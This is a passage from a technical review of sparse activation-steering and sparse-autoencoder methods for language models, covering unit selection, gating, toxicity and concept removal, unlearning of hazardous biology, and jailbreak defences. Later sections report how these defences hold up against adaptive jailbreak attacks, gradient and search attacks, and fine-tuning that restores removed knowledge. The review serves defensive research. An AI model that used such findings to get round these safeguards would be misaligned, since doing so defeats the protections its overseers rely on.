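| AUSteer, heads | Up to 100 | 59.6% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| AUSteer, MLPs | Up to 100 | 61.3% | 84.0% | 81.5% |

AUSteer has two settings, k (the number of units) and α, and the best values varied widely between tasks. Feng and colleagues ran a full sweep for the main results, but they also tried choosing both settings with only 100 validation examples. On Llama, this lowered the MLP version's average from 61.34% to 61.03%, still ahead of SADI. So even if the full sweep used test data to choose the settings, that would explain little of AUSteer's lead.

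More seriously, the comparison leaves out the two versions of SADI that, like AUSteer, select single units. Wang and colleagues report 76.25% on BoolQ for the hidden-state version, against 76.27% for the better AUSteer version. On the three commonsense tests, the averages on Llama are 70.0% for the hidden-state version, 70.5% for AUSteer's MLP version, and 68.7% for SADI with whole heads. The hidden-state version, which was already available in 2025, therefore achieves most of AUSteer's apparent gain over SADI with whole heads on those tests.

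SADI's hidden-state version was unreliable elsewhere, though. It cut accuracy from 65.1% to 56.0% on StoryCloze, a test of choosing story endings, and from 71.8% to 49.4% on BoolQ with Mistral 7B. AUSteer improved on the unsteered model in every reported task, including tests with models of up to 70 billion parameters.

An ablation on Gemma 2 9B separates the parts of AUSteer's MLP version:

| Version | Average accuracy |
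|---|---|
| Unsteered | 78.21% |
| Random units | 79.08% |
| Fixed vector instead of rescaling | 82.05% |
| Same strength for every unit | 83.04% |
| Units chosen by SADI's average difference | 83.12% |
| Full AUSteer | 83.96% |

Random selection keeps 15% of the gain, whereas SADI's rule keeps 85%. Using some relevant signal to choose the units evidently matters much more than counting instead of averaging.

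### Few units, but large changes

Feng and colleagues also let AUSteer change more units on COPA, using Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Units changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Under 100 | 82.8% |
| 200 | 77.2% |
| 500 | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 70.8% |
| 3,000 | 70.6% |
| 5,000 | 70.4% |
| 10,000 | 70.4% |

They conclude that changing 5,000 or more units is worse than changing none. The difference is two questions out of 500, so a safer conclusion is that the benefit disappeared.

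This reflects AUSteer's formula more than dense steering itself. Contrastive activation addition changes all 4,096 units of a layer and raised COPA accuracy on the same model to 75.2%. It changes each unit in proportion to the average difference between good and bad examples, so a unit with no difference is left unchanged. AUSteer's r is at least 0.5 even for a useless unit (unless there are ties), so that unit gets at least half the strength of a perfect one. AUSteer therefore needs a short list of units.

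The phrase "steering less" in the paper's title is true only of the number of units changed, since the change to each unit can be large. The best values of α lay between 8 and 100. With α = 50, AUSteer multiplies a unit by 46 if r⁺ = 0.9 and by −44 if r⁻ = 0.9. Feng and colleagues write that rescaling preserves an activation's sign, but for units that are usually lower in good examples, this holds only if αr⁻ is below 1, and their settings put it far above 1.

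Rescaling can also move a unit's value in the wrong direction. For example, if a unit averages −1 in good examples and −3 in bad ones, γ is positive because the unit is higher in the good examples. With γ = 1, a value of −2 becomes −4, which is further from the good average. Adding a fixed amount would avoid this but did worse in the ablation, so such cases may be uncommon among the top-ranked units or may matter less than adapting to the input.

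Feng and colleagues had people rate the fluency of open-ended replies, and their method did slightly better than SADI on all three models. They did not measure how the edits affected unrelated abilities. This is a notable gap because few of the selected units were shared between tasks, and there is no obvious reason to expect an edit tuned for one task to be harmless on another.

### GAPS: a fixed gate and a moving gate

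SADI and AUSteer choose their units once. GAPS (Fereidouni et al., 2026) also checks at each token whether a unit needs to change. It works inside an existing token gate, either CAST's or DSAS's, and applies two more gates to each unit of the residual stream.

The separability gate is fixed. For each unit d, it uses the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random unwanted example has a higher value than a random wanted one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the unit carries no information about the concept by itself. Even a useless unit will differ from 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of

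σ_0 = √[(N_u + N_w + 1) / (12 N_u N_w)]

where N_u and N_w are the numbers of unwanted and wanted examples. The gate keeps unit d if

|AUROC_d − 0.5| > 7σ_0

With 700 examples of each kind, σ_0 = √(1,401 / 5,880,000) = 0.0154, and 7σ_0 = 0.108. The gate therefore keeps units whose AUROC is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. Even with 2,560 units in Gemma-3 4B, a cut-off of about 5.1σ_0 would already make it very unlikely that any useless unit passed.

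A reliable difference can be small. If a unit's values for the two kinds of example follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.61 means the averages are only about 0.4 standard deviations apart. For toxicity, Fereidouni and colleagues used 5,000 examples of each kind, which moves the cut-offs to 0.46 and 0.54, so averages 0.14 standard deviations apart are enough.

The posterior gate moves with the input. It fits one bell curve to the unit's values in unwanted examples and another to its values in wanted ones, and opens if the current value h fits the unwanted curve better:

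N(h; μ_u, σ_u²) / [N(h; μ_u, σ_u²) + N(h; μ_w, σ_w²)] > 0.5

Here N(h; μ, σ²) is the height at h of a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The gates combine with the token gate g and the steering vector v = μ_w − μ_u:

h ← h + α · g · (m_sep ⊙ m_post) ⊙ v

If the two curves are equally wide, the posterior gate opens when h is closer to the unwanted average. If their widths differ, the gate can also open on the wrong side of the wanted average. Suppose the wanted values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the unwanted values average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. The wider curve is higher in both tails, so the gate opens above 1.18 and also below −1.85. At −2, the steering vector pushes the unit down by 1 (with α = 1), away from both averages. Requiring h to be on the unwanted side of the wanted average would prevent this with almost no downside.

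### What the two gates contribute

Fereidouni and colleagues tested each gate alone and both together, always choosing the strength that changed behaviour most within their limits on perplexity and MMLU. These are the results with DSAS as the token gate. Toxicity is the share of toxic continuations, and the concept scores are percentages of the unsteered model's:

| Gates | Toxicity, Gemma-3 4B | Toxicity, Qwen-3 1.7B | Concept, Gemma | Concept, Qwen |
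|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52% | 6.42% | 100 | 100 |
| DSAS alone | 3.52% | 4.06% | 68.0 | 66.4 |
| With separability gate | 2.06% | 3.18% | 71.3 | 63.9 |
| With posterior gate | 1.26% | 1.86% | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| With both | 0.48% | 2.32% | 53.1 | 59.2 |

The posterior gate was more useful than the separability gate, beating it in seven of the eight combinations of model, token gate and task, including the tests with CAST. It also beat a simpler moving gate in all eight. The simpler gate opens whenever a value lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the unwanted average, so it steers many values that fit the wanted examples just as well. Adding the separability gate to the posterior gate helped in six of the eight combinations.

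The best toxicity result is 24 toxic continuations out of 5,000, compared with 176 for DSAS alone and 326 without steering. Fereidouni and colleagues chose the factor of 7 in the separability gate using this same model and task, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. Other factors between 5 and 9 gave 0.40–0.70%, so the choice made little difference. The improvement was smaller with CAST, from 3.70% to 2.14% on Gemma. Steering at layer 18 instead of layer 15 also gave better tradeoffs than the token gates alone.

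Nobody checked whether the steered continuations still made sense, which weakens the evidence. The perplexity limit covers only Wikipedia sentences, and a classifier may well rate garbled text as non-toxic. A fluency score for the continuations would show how much of the drop to 0.48% is real.

Concept removal was harder. The aim was to stop the model from mentioning one of seven subjects, including football, babies and churches. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each continuation referred to the subject. Even with both gates, 49–61% of the original references remained on average, depending on the model and the token gate. On Gemma, the separability gate by itself made removal worse with either token gate. This may be because Fereidouni and colleagues kept the factor of 7 they had chosen for toxicity, which gave a much stricter cut-off with the smaller samples. The gate may have dropped units that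 were useful but not clearly separable with 700 examples.

### Judging units one at a time

AUSteer and GAPS both score each unit separately. This works well if later layers read a concept by adding up contributions from many units, since each contribution then counts regardless of the others. The units may also be redundant. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that a steering vector kept most of its effect when most of its units were dropped, and that even dropping a sizeable share at random did little harm. If many different subsets work, a method can succeed without finding one particular subset, and its success doesn't show that the concept is stored only in the units it selected.

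Scoring units separately fails when the information lies in how they relate to each other. Suppose two units share a component s that depends on the topic and takes the values 0, 10, 20, ..., 90. Unwanted examples have the values (s + 1, s) and wanted ones (s, s + 1). The difference between the units classifies every example correctly, but each unit alone is nearly useless, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.45. With 700 examples of each kind, GAPS would discard both units.

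With 5,000 examples, the selection step would keep both units, but the posterior gate would then respond mostly to the topic. Each unit's two averages are 45 and 46, so the gate compares each value with 45.5. The unwanted example (21, 20) and the wanted example (20, 21) both fall below 45.5 on both units, so the gate treats them the same way, leaving the first unit alone and steering the second.

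AUSteer's pairs improve the selection. If the good and bad examples in a pair share a topic, s cancels out and both units get a perfect score. But the rescaling then undoes this advantage. With α = 1, it turns (21, 20) into (0, 40) instead of the correct (20, 21). Plain dense steering gives exactly the correct result because it adds v, which is (−1, 1).

Modelling all the units jointly would fix the problem in principle, but for Gemma-3 4B it would require estimating about 3.3 million variances and covariances for each concept from 700 examples. DSAS's probe avoids this by learning one weighted sum of the units, so in the combined method the token gate can use relations between units that the unit gates ignore. Learned masks also avoid this estimation. JoLA trains its gates on attention heads together, as De Cao and colleagues did with gates on single units, so whether a gate stays open depends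 on which others are open.

A single unit may not be a natural thing to select. The same activation vector can be described using different sets of axes, and a concept that involves two units on one set may involve hundreds on another. Inside an MLP, however, the axes are not arbitrary, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject. They set all but a chosen group of units to their average values and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. About 200 units inside the MLPs were enough to preserve the preference almost completely. They needed about 100 times as many when they chose from the MLPs' outputs instead.

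By that standard, the current methods intervene in the less favourable places, since AUSteer's MLP version changes the MLP's outputs and GAPS changes the residual stream. Even there, AUSteer's selected units did far better than random ones, so the axes can't be entirely arbitrary. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, report that a mask on the residual stream stops working after the steering direction is randomly rotated. However, a randomly rotated direction would probably do little even without a mask. A cleaner test would keep the steering direction fixed, choose the same number of units along randomly rotated axes, and compare the results at equal strength.

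## Sparse autoencoder features as triggers and targets in safety work

If single units aren't natural things to select, SAE features may be a better choice. The SAE measures how active feature i is with an encoder vector w_i, roughly as

f_i(h) = max(0, w_i · h + b_i)

A designer can use a feature's activation f_i as a trigger, opening a gate when f_i passes a threshold. The designer can also use the feature's decoder direction d_i as a target, adding or subtracting it to steer the model.

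The trigger and the target can come from different features, and some methods use only a trigger or only a target. Ablation, which sets a feature to zero, uses one feature for both. If the designer keeps the SAE's reconstruction error, ablation subtracts f_i(h) · d_i from the activation, so it changes nothing at tokens where the feature is inactive and removes only the feature's contribution elsewhere.

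### Features that detect and features that steer

An SAE's training doesn't require a feature that detects a concept to be good at producing it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features a separate score for each role. They start from the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction would promote most if it fed straight into the model's word scores. The input score looks at the tokens that activate the feature most strongly and is the share of them that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral opening "In my experience," and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, the score is about

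(1 − r/V) · p

A very likely token also has a rank near 1, so a high score mostly means a high p.

A feature in Gemma 2 can score high in one role and near zero in the other. One feature responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. After the prompt "She saw a", moderate amplification of this feature led the model to write about a teacher. Stronger amplification made it repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Another feature promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With the right amplification of this feature, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

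The "primary" feature would make a good trigger but a useless target. The "hair" feature is a good target, but the tokens that activate it most are not hair words. It may fire when the model is about to write about hair. If so, it would be a poor detector of the subject, but it would trigger an intervention in time to stop the model from writing about it. Arad and colleagues didn't test features as triggers, so this is only a guess.

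Among 6,800 features from two sizes of Gemma 2, few scored high on both detection and steering. Features in the first half of the layers were mostly suited to detection, and those in the last third to steering. Features in between tended to score low on both, which is inconvenient because steering methods usually act in the middle layers.

Discarding features with output scores below 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in a steered continuation from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This test is partly circular, since the same list of tokens defines both the score and success. A more independent test is AxBench, a benchmark which tests whether a model can work a given concept into its replies. A looser filter raised the combined AxBench score for concept, fluency and instruction following from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. These scores are 1.9 and 1.2 times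 those of the unfiltered run by Arad and colleagues, who describe a two- to threefold improvement relative to the benchmark's published SAE results. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead of steering scored about 1.07.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) reaches a similar position with a different method. Labelling features from labelled datasets, instead of having a language model describe them, made SAE steering much stronger than AxBench had reported, though still not fully competitive with prompting. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to screen features without running the model. They found that how closely a feature's decoder direction was surrounded by others partly predicted how strongly they had to steer the feature for a fixed effect, with rank correlations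 of up to 0.55 in magnitude. The prediction was weaker in deep layers.

### Toxicity features at three levels of intervention

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) chose features by what activates them. They ran a sequence of profane and derogatory terms through SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. At each layer, they took either the five features with the strongest activations or the ten that fired on the most tokens. They then read published descriptions of the features and discarded irrelevant features, which left three to eight per layer.

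They compared ablation with three levels of steering:

| Level | Where steering acts | What it subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Every token | The single feature that worked best |
| Per input | Every token, if any token in the input activates a toxicity feature | The most active of the triggered features |
| Per token | Only tokens that activate a toxicity feature | Every feature that fired there |

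The per-token version is a hard gate for each feature:

h ← h − Σ_i α_i · 1[w_i · h > θ] · d_i

Here 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The strength α_i is between 0.5 and 2.5 times the feature's largest activation on the SAE's training data, so the intervention subtracts much more than ablation does. If a token activates the feature at a fifth of its maximum, the strongest setting removes 12.5 times what the feature contributed.

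Goyal and colleagues had each model write up to 20 tokens in response to each of 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and a classifier scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 1. Ablation lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 on GPT-2 and 0.05–0.08 on Gemma. Constant steering at high strength brought it close to zero on GPT-2 and down to 0.11 on Gemma, lower than prompting, fine-tuning and three other methods did.

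The near-zero result on GPT-2 means little, however, because almost everything the model wrote under constant steering at strengths of 1.5 and above was incoherent, according to a language model that judged the fluency of 250 continuations. Conditional steering, whether per input or per token, kept more of GPT-2's text at least partly fluent but removed less toxicity. Per-token steering reduced toxicity by 0.05–0.12 less than per-input steering did.

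Steering harmed Gemma's fluency much less. Fluency stayed roughly stable at every level, except that per-input steering at the highest strength produced noticeably more incoherent text at layer 20. The two conditional levels reduced toxicity almost as much as constant steering did. Per-token steering did better than per-input steering at layer 20 and worse at layer 10. Goyal and colleagues suggest that Gemma may tolerate steering better because of its size or the different design of its SAE, but they didn't separate the two effects.

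The comparison between levels also mixes the effect of the trigger with the choice of target. For constant steering, Goyal and colleagues tried the features one at a time and reported the best, which selects for features that steer well. The conditional levels use whichever features fire, and some of these may be like the "primary" feature. Subtracting the same feature at all three levels would isolate the trigger's effect.

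On seven standard benchmarks, constant steering at the highest strength lowered scores by at most about 6% for GPT-2 Small and 2% for Gemma. This is reassuring for Gemma, but less so for GPT-2 Small, which scores near chance on several of these tests, so its scores had little room to fall. GPT-2 Small also could not write a coherent sentence at the same setting.

Features can also be too narrow. When the researchers replaced Gemma's SAE of about 16,000 features with one of 65,000, constant steering left toxicity 0.062 higher on average. The larger SAE had split toxicity into several more specific features, and subtracting one of them missed the rest. Subtracting the sum of these features' directions reduced the gap to 0.01. A trigger based on only one of these features would presumably miss some cases for the same reason.

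Goyal and colleagues also asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma about the history of swear words and the harm that slurs do. With per-token steering, the model still gave informative answers but censored or garbled some offensive words. They call this the ideal outcome, but censoring a slur quoted in a history lesson would be a false alarm.

### Counting firings before acting

A feature activating on a single token is weak evidence of what a whole text is about. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), which count the tokens that activate the chosen features to determine whether to intervene. The goal is unlearning, which means making a model behave as if it had never learned certain material, such as hazardous biology.

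DSG selects features by comparing their average squared activation on the material to forget with that on ordinary text. It keeps those with the highest ratios and then, from these, the ones most active on the material to forget, usually 10 to 20. Muhamed and colleagues justify this with a simplified model in which the effect of ablating feature i on the output is

(‖u_i‖² / 2σ²) × average of f_i(h)²

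where u_i is the change in output per unit of activation and σ² is the variance of the output. The ratio between two datasets doesn't depend on u_i, because it cancels. But ranking different features by activation alone ignores u_i, and that is exactly what separates the "hair" feature from the "primary" one. The selection rule therefore finds good triggers more reliably than good targets.

For an input of T tokens, the trigger is

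ρ = (number of tokens at which at least one selected feature fires) / T

DSG acts if ρ exceeds a threshold, usually the 95th percentile of ρ on passages from Wikipedia. Using the 95th percentile gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% per passage on similar text. Suppose the threshold is 12% and a question activates the selected features at 9 of its 30 tokens. Then ρ is 30%, and DSG sets every selected feature to a large negative value at every token. If ρ were 10%, DSG would change nothing.

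Muhamed and colleagues tested DSG on Gemma 2 2B with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. They used only the 522 questions that the unmodified model answered correctly in every order of the four options, so it scores 100% by construction and guessing gives 25%. They filtered the general-knowledge questions in the same way:

| Method | Hazardous biology (lower is better) | General knowledge |
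|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 100% | 100% |
| Earlier SAE method, acting wherever a feature fires | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU, a fine-tuning method | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| DSG | 29.6% | 99.3% |

The best evidence that the trigger helps is an ablation that kept DSG's features but intervened wherever one of them fired, regardless of the rest of the input. With strong clamping, the ablation also removed the hazardous knowledge, but it lowered general accuracy, which stayed above 99% with the full method.

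The general-knowledge questions made false alarms easy to avoid, though. They covered history, geography, computer science and human ageing, with biology replacing computer science when the target was cybersecurity. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether DSG would block a legitimate question in a neighbouring field. A harder test used BBC news articles, with the material to forget and the material to keep drawn from the same distribution. DSG cut the score on questions about the material to forget from 29.5 to 0.4, and on questions about the material to keep only from 26.8 to 25.7. Word-for-word recall of the articles to forget fell by only 44%. What the features detect in this test is less clear, since broad topics shouldn't distinguish the two sets.

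DSG also worked with features that Muhamed and colleagues found by searching published feature descriptions for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity". They call this zero-shot, but they had to try a range of thresholds. The best thresholds differed so much (60% of tokens for biology and 20% for cybersecurity) that a designer with no examples would have had trouble guessing them.

A related design, layer-gated sparse steering, uses the current activation to determine whether to intervene. According to a blog post, *Literature Review*, it checks an SAE feature for the unwanted behaviour at two or three layers and injects a suppressing vector only if the feature is above a threshold. The post reports that ordinary steering lowered helpfulness scores by up to 8%, while gated steering lowered them by under 2% and kept over 90% of the protection against jailbreaks. These figures are secondhand and deserve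 little weight until checked against the original paper. The reviewer also worries that thresholds calibrated on handcrafted jailbreak prompts may be brittle.

### Targets without a trigger

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents CC-Delta, a jailbreak defence that uses features only as targets. Assogba and colleagues run each harmful request through the model twice, once alone and once inside a jailbreak prompt. They compare features at the request's tokens, which are the same in both runs, so any difference must come from the surrounding text. For each request, they average each feature over those tokens in each run and subtract the jailbreak average from the plain one.

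CC-Delta then discards features that differ in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflect formatting, and uses a statistical test to remove those without a consistent shift. It ranks the rest by the size of the median difference relative to its spread and keeps the top n. During generation, it moves each selected feature by its average difference Δ_i towards its value for the plain request.

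Because the decoder only adds up directions, the whole procedure reduces to adding one fixed vector at every token except special ones such as those that mark a user's turn:

h ← h + α Σ_i Δ_i d_i

Suppose two selected features have decoder directions (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and average differences of 2 and 1. With α = 1, the vector is (2, 3, 1), which changes all three units. So CC-Delta is sparse in features but dense in units and tokens. The SAE doesn't need to run during generation, which makes the steering step 13 to 29 times faster.

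Assogba and colleagues tested four models against thirteen attacks. Six attacks wrap the request in a template, six rewrite it, and one adapts its prompt to the model's replies. They trained on five of the wrappers. The table covers the twelve fixed attacks and shows a safety score, which is 100 if no reply is harmful. For the two steering methods, it uses the settings that gave the highest safety while lowering no measure of knowledge, instruction following or fluency by more than 10 points:

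| Model | Unsteered | Safety reminder in the prompt | Contrastive activation addition | CC-Delta | External filter on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 78.9 |

CC-Delta beat dense steering on all four models, but its lead on Gemma 2 9B was only 0.4 points. On that model, dense steering did better against the attacks seen in training. CC-Delta's lead was more consistent on unfamiliar attacks. CC-Delta also has two settings to adjust, the number of features and the strength, while dense steering has one. The extra setting makes it easier to find a combination that just satisfies the limit.

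CC-Delta compares less well with simpler defences. On Llama, a reminder in the prompt gave more safety than CC-Delta and did almost no damage. The external filter also did better than CC-Delta on every model at this limit, although Assogba and colleagues didn't measure how many harmless prompts it would block. With no limit on damage, CC-Delta's safety score reached about 99 on every model, but fluency fell to between 0 and 20%.

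Since CC-Delta has no trigger, it also steers harmless prompts. At the 10-point limit, accuracy in following precise instructions fell by 7–9 points, while MMLU accuracy fell by at most 2.6. Assogba and colleagues also tested for unnecessary refusals on 16,072 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. As they increased the steering, compliance with these prompts declined more slowly than instruction following or fluency. A wrapper such as DSAS could in principle add a gate and avoid some of these losses.

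The selected features would not make good triggers. All of the top 25 on Llama were less active in jailbreak prompts, and 19 never fired there in the training data. A gate that opened only when one of these features fired would stay closed during most of the attacks. The features' descriptions also do not explain their effect. The first is about freedom of speech, but others are about musicians, health drinks and Java code.

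Ablations on Llama suggest that how features are chosen matters more than simply using an SAE. Comparing whole prompts instead of matching tokens worsened the tradeoff between safety and usefulness, as did skipping the statistical test. With both steps removed, safety was high but the model became almost useless. Matching tokens did not help dense steering, which Assogba and colleagues take as evidence that the method needs sparse features. They didn't try the full selection procedure on single units, which would test this more directly.

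Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, select single units, but their method also has no trigger. They train a steering vector and a mask together to make the model prefer one response over another, so the mask selects units for their effect on behaviour. With 10–30% of the units, the method kept 97–100% of the dense vector's effect on traits such as power-seeking. However, as they write it, the penalty meant to make the mask sparse has a random sign, positive as often as negative. It therefore averages to zero over training, and the sparsity may come mainly from the threshold they apply at the end.

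### What defenders have measured about robustness

An attacker can evade a gate that reads activations, and earlier work has found that small changes to an input can shift SAE features. The defenders have measured how much protection remains against a determined attacker.

Against the adaptive attack, Assogba and colleagues report these safety scores for CC-Delta and for contrastive activation addition (CAA), with the largest permitted loss on any measure of usefulness in the column headings:

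| Model | Unsteered | CAA, 10 points | CC-Delta, 10 points | CAA, 25 points | CC-Delta, 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 24.4 | 29.6 | 48.4 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 21.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 18.3 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3 | 21.1 | 36.4 | 27.5 | 62.9 |

CC-Delta was clearly the better of the two, but at the stricter limit, models using it were still much less safe than undefended models were against the fixed attacks. The external filter scored 36–39 on the same attack. CC-Delta did better than the filter on three of the models at the looser limit, where average usefulness had fallen by 10 to 13 points.

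*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) tests how inserting an SAE, without steering any of its features, affects attacks on a model. The SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation at one layer, which discarded whatever the SAE failed to capture. Across six models, the median success rate fell from 55% to 19% for an attack that uses the model's gradients, and from 19% to 10% for a search-based attack. The paper is inconsistent about whether the attacker optimized the attacks against the model with the SAE in place, which would be the harder test.

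The benefit was smaller for ready-made jailbreak prompts and depended on how the replies were judged. The average success rate was 23% without the SAE and 16% with it according to one classifier, and 45% and 41% according to another, while a check for refusal phrases showed no real difference. The benefit also depended on the SAE's layer. On Gemma 2 9B, attacks prepared against the original model succeeded 0.9% of the time with the SAE at layer 5 and 51% of the time with it at layer 35. But the SAE at layer 5 also made the model answer harmful requests more often when no attack was attached, so reconstruction can damage a model's own refusals.

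Sparser SAEs gave more protection in these tests. On Gemma, the attack success rate rose from 0.9% to 21% as the average number of active features increased from 11 to 310. Sparsity doesn't seem to have the same benefit for steering. Assogba and colleagues tried 13 SAEs with CC-Delta and found no consistent link between sparsity and the balance of safety and usefulness.

Muhamed and colleagues studied a different threat, in which someone fine-tunes the model on the hazardous questions to restore the knowledge. After RMU alone, accuracy on these questions recovered quickly. When DSG was added to RMU during use, accuracy stayed near the guessing level of 25% through all ten rounds of training. With DSG alone, accuracy recovered gradually if DSG ran only after the fine-tuning. If DSG also ran during the fine-tuning, accuracy stayed low for about seven rounds, but the model lost some general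 knowledge. DSG protects only against attackers who reach the model through a company's service, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

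## Whether a sparse intervention is also a localized one

An intervention is sparse if it edits few activations, and localized if it changes little besides the behaviour it targets. Counting the edited units, features or tokens is enough to check sparsity, but checking localization requires running the model and measuring what else it does differently. Neither property implies the other, although supporters of SAE steering often cite the small number of edits as a reason to expect few side effects.

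### Each property without the other

Suppose a model computes two scores from two units. The score for the target behaviour is x_1 + x_2, and the score for an unrelated behaviour is x_1 − x_2. Raising the first unit by 2 raises both scores by 2. Raising both units by 1 also raises the target score by 2, but leaves the unrelated score unchanged. The second edit is less sparse but more localized. It is also smaller, with a length of 1.4 instead of 2.

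Editing only a few neurons doesn't guarantee a small effect. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report the most extreme case of a sparse edit with broad effects in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They ranked a model's neurons by how much each one reacted to noise in the input, then set them to zero one by one until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In Gemma-7B, three neurons were enough, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. Guessing uniformly among the tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of only about 256,000. The collapse could also be sudden. When asked for the capital of France, a 70-billion-parameter model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one critical neuron at zero, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with three. They searched for the most damaging neurons, so editing three ordinary ones would rarely do this.

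Side effects also vary between equally sparse edits. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered one SAE feature at a time, at the last token only, and counted how many features in a later layer moved noticeably, relative to the size of the change in next-token scores. By this measure, features in Llama 3.1 8B that were predicted to steer cleanly disturbed about a quarter fewer later features than those predicted not to. The count overstates side effects because it includes features that ought to move, such as later features about hair when the steered feature is for hair.

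The best evidence that a dense intervention can be localized comes from *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to score steered replies on 67 behaviours. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards showing initiative significantly changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed only 9, even though both edits touched the same number of activations. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, so density alone doesn't cause noticeable side effects.

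Nine behaviours still changed, so the effect was not fully localized. Ong and colleagues steered each direction over the widest range that left the text intact, so differences in steering strength may explain part of the gap between 9 and 36. On average, steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. Most of the variation followed a single trade-off between elaborate and terse replies.

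The angle between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. It also can't explain effects that depend on which of the two behaviors is steered. For example, steering towards thoroughness made Gemma-3-4B disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. An orthogonality penalty like MAT-Steer's therefore doesn't guarantee that steering vectors won't interfere with each other.

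### Comparing sparse and dense methods fairly

*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026; not the group that built FGAS) examined how the choice of comparison affects claims about SAE steering. It compared SAE and dense interventions on a safety-related behaviour in four models. An output counted only if a safety classifier detected the target behaviour and the text passed automatic checks for length, variety and repetition. A second classifier, which judges whether a reply carries out the behaviour, then rescored the outputs.

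Luo and colleagues compared the two methods at equal effect and at equal perturbation. At equal effect, both methods produce the target behaviour equally often, and the comparison shows how much each one disrupts the model. At equal perturbation, both change the residual stream by the same relative amount, and the comparison shows how often each one produces that behaviour. Luo and colleagues treat more behaviour per unit of perturbation as a practical sign of localization.

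On Gemma-2-9B, the answer at equal perturbation depended on where the dense method acted. The table shows the rate of the target behaviour under the SAE intervention minus the rate under dense steering:

| Dense method | Perturbation about 0.15 | About 0.20 | About 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every layer | +0.094 | +0.104 | +0.066 |
| At the SAE's layer only | −0.034 | −0.058 | −0.286 |
| At the SAE's layer, within the subspace of the edited features | −0.006 | −0.037 | −0.204 |

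Every difference except −0.006 is statistically significant. The SAE has a clear lead in the first row, but the comparison is uneven because the dense method's perturbation was divided among all the layers. At the lowest level, its coefficient was 0.05 at each layer, compared with 0.16 when it was applied at one layer. Dense steering did better when both methods were applied at the same layer.

The third row also rules out the explanation that dense steering wins because it can use directions the SAE features don't offer. Dense steering did at least as well as the SAE intervention even when limited to combinations of the edited features' decoder directions. The second classifier gave the same ranking. At the highest perturbation, it detected the target behaviour in 14.5% of outputs with the SAE intervention, 38.2% with dense steering at the same layer, and 29.1% with dense steering limited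 to those decoder directions. GSM8K accuracy was also 11 to 12 points lower with the SAE intervention than with the two dense methods.

The advantage over dense steering at every layer was much larger on two other models, but neither had a same-layer comparison. On Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE led by 0.30 to 0.38 at equal perturbation. The dense method never produced the behaviour in more than 5.7% of outputs, even at more than twice the largest SAE perturbation, so the two could not be compared at equal effect. With a baseline that barely works at any strength, we can't tell whether sparsity is what helped. On Gemma-2-27B, the SAE reached 75% with a perturbation of 0.28, while the smallest dense perturbation tested, 0.60, reached 43%. Luo and colleagues could not measure how much the intervention harmed that model's reasoning, because they ran it in a compressed form that scored only 12% on GSM8K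 without any intervention.

#### Why perturbation size is a poor substitute

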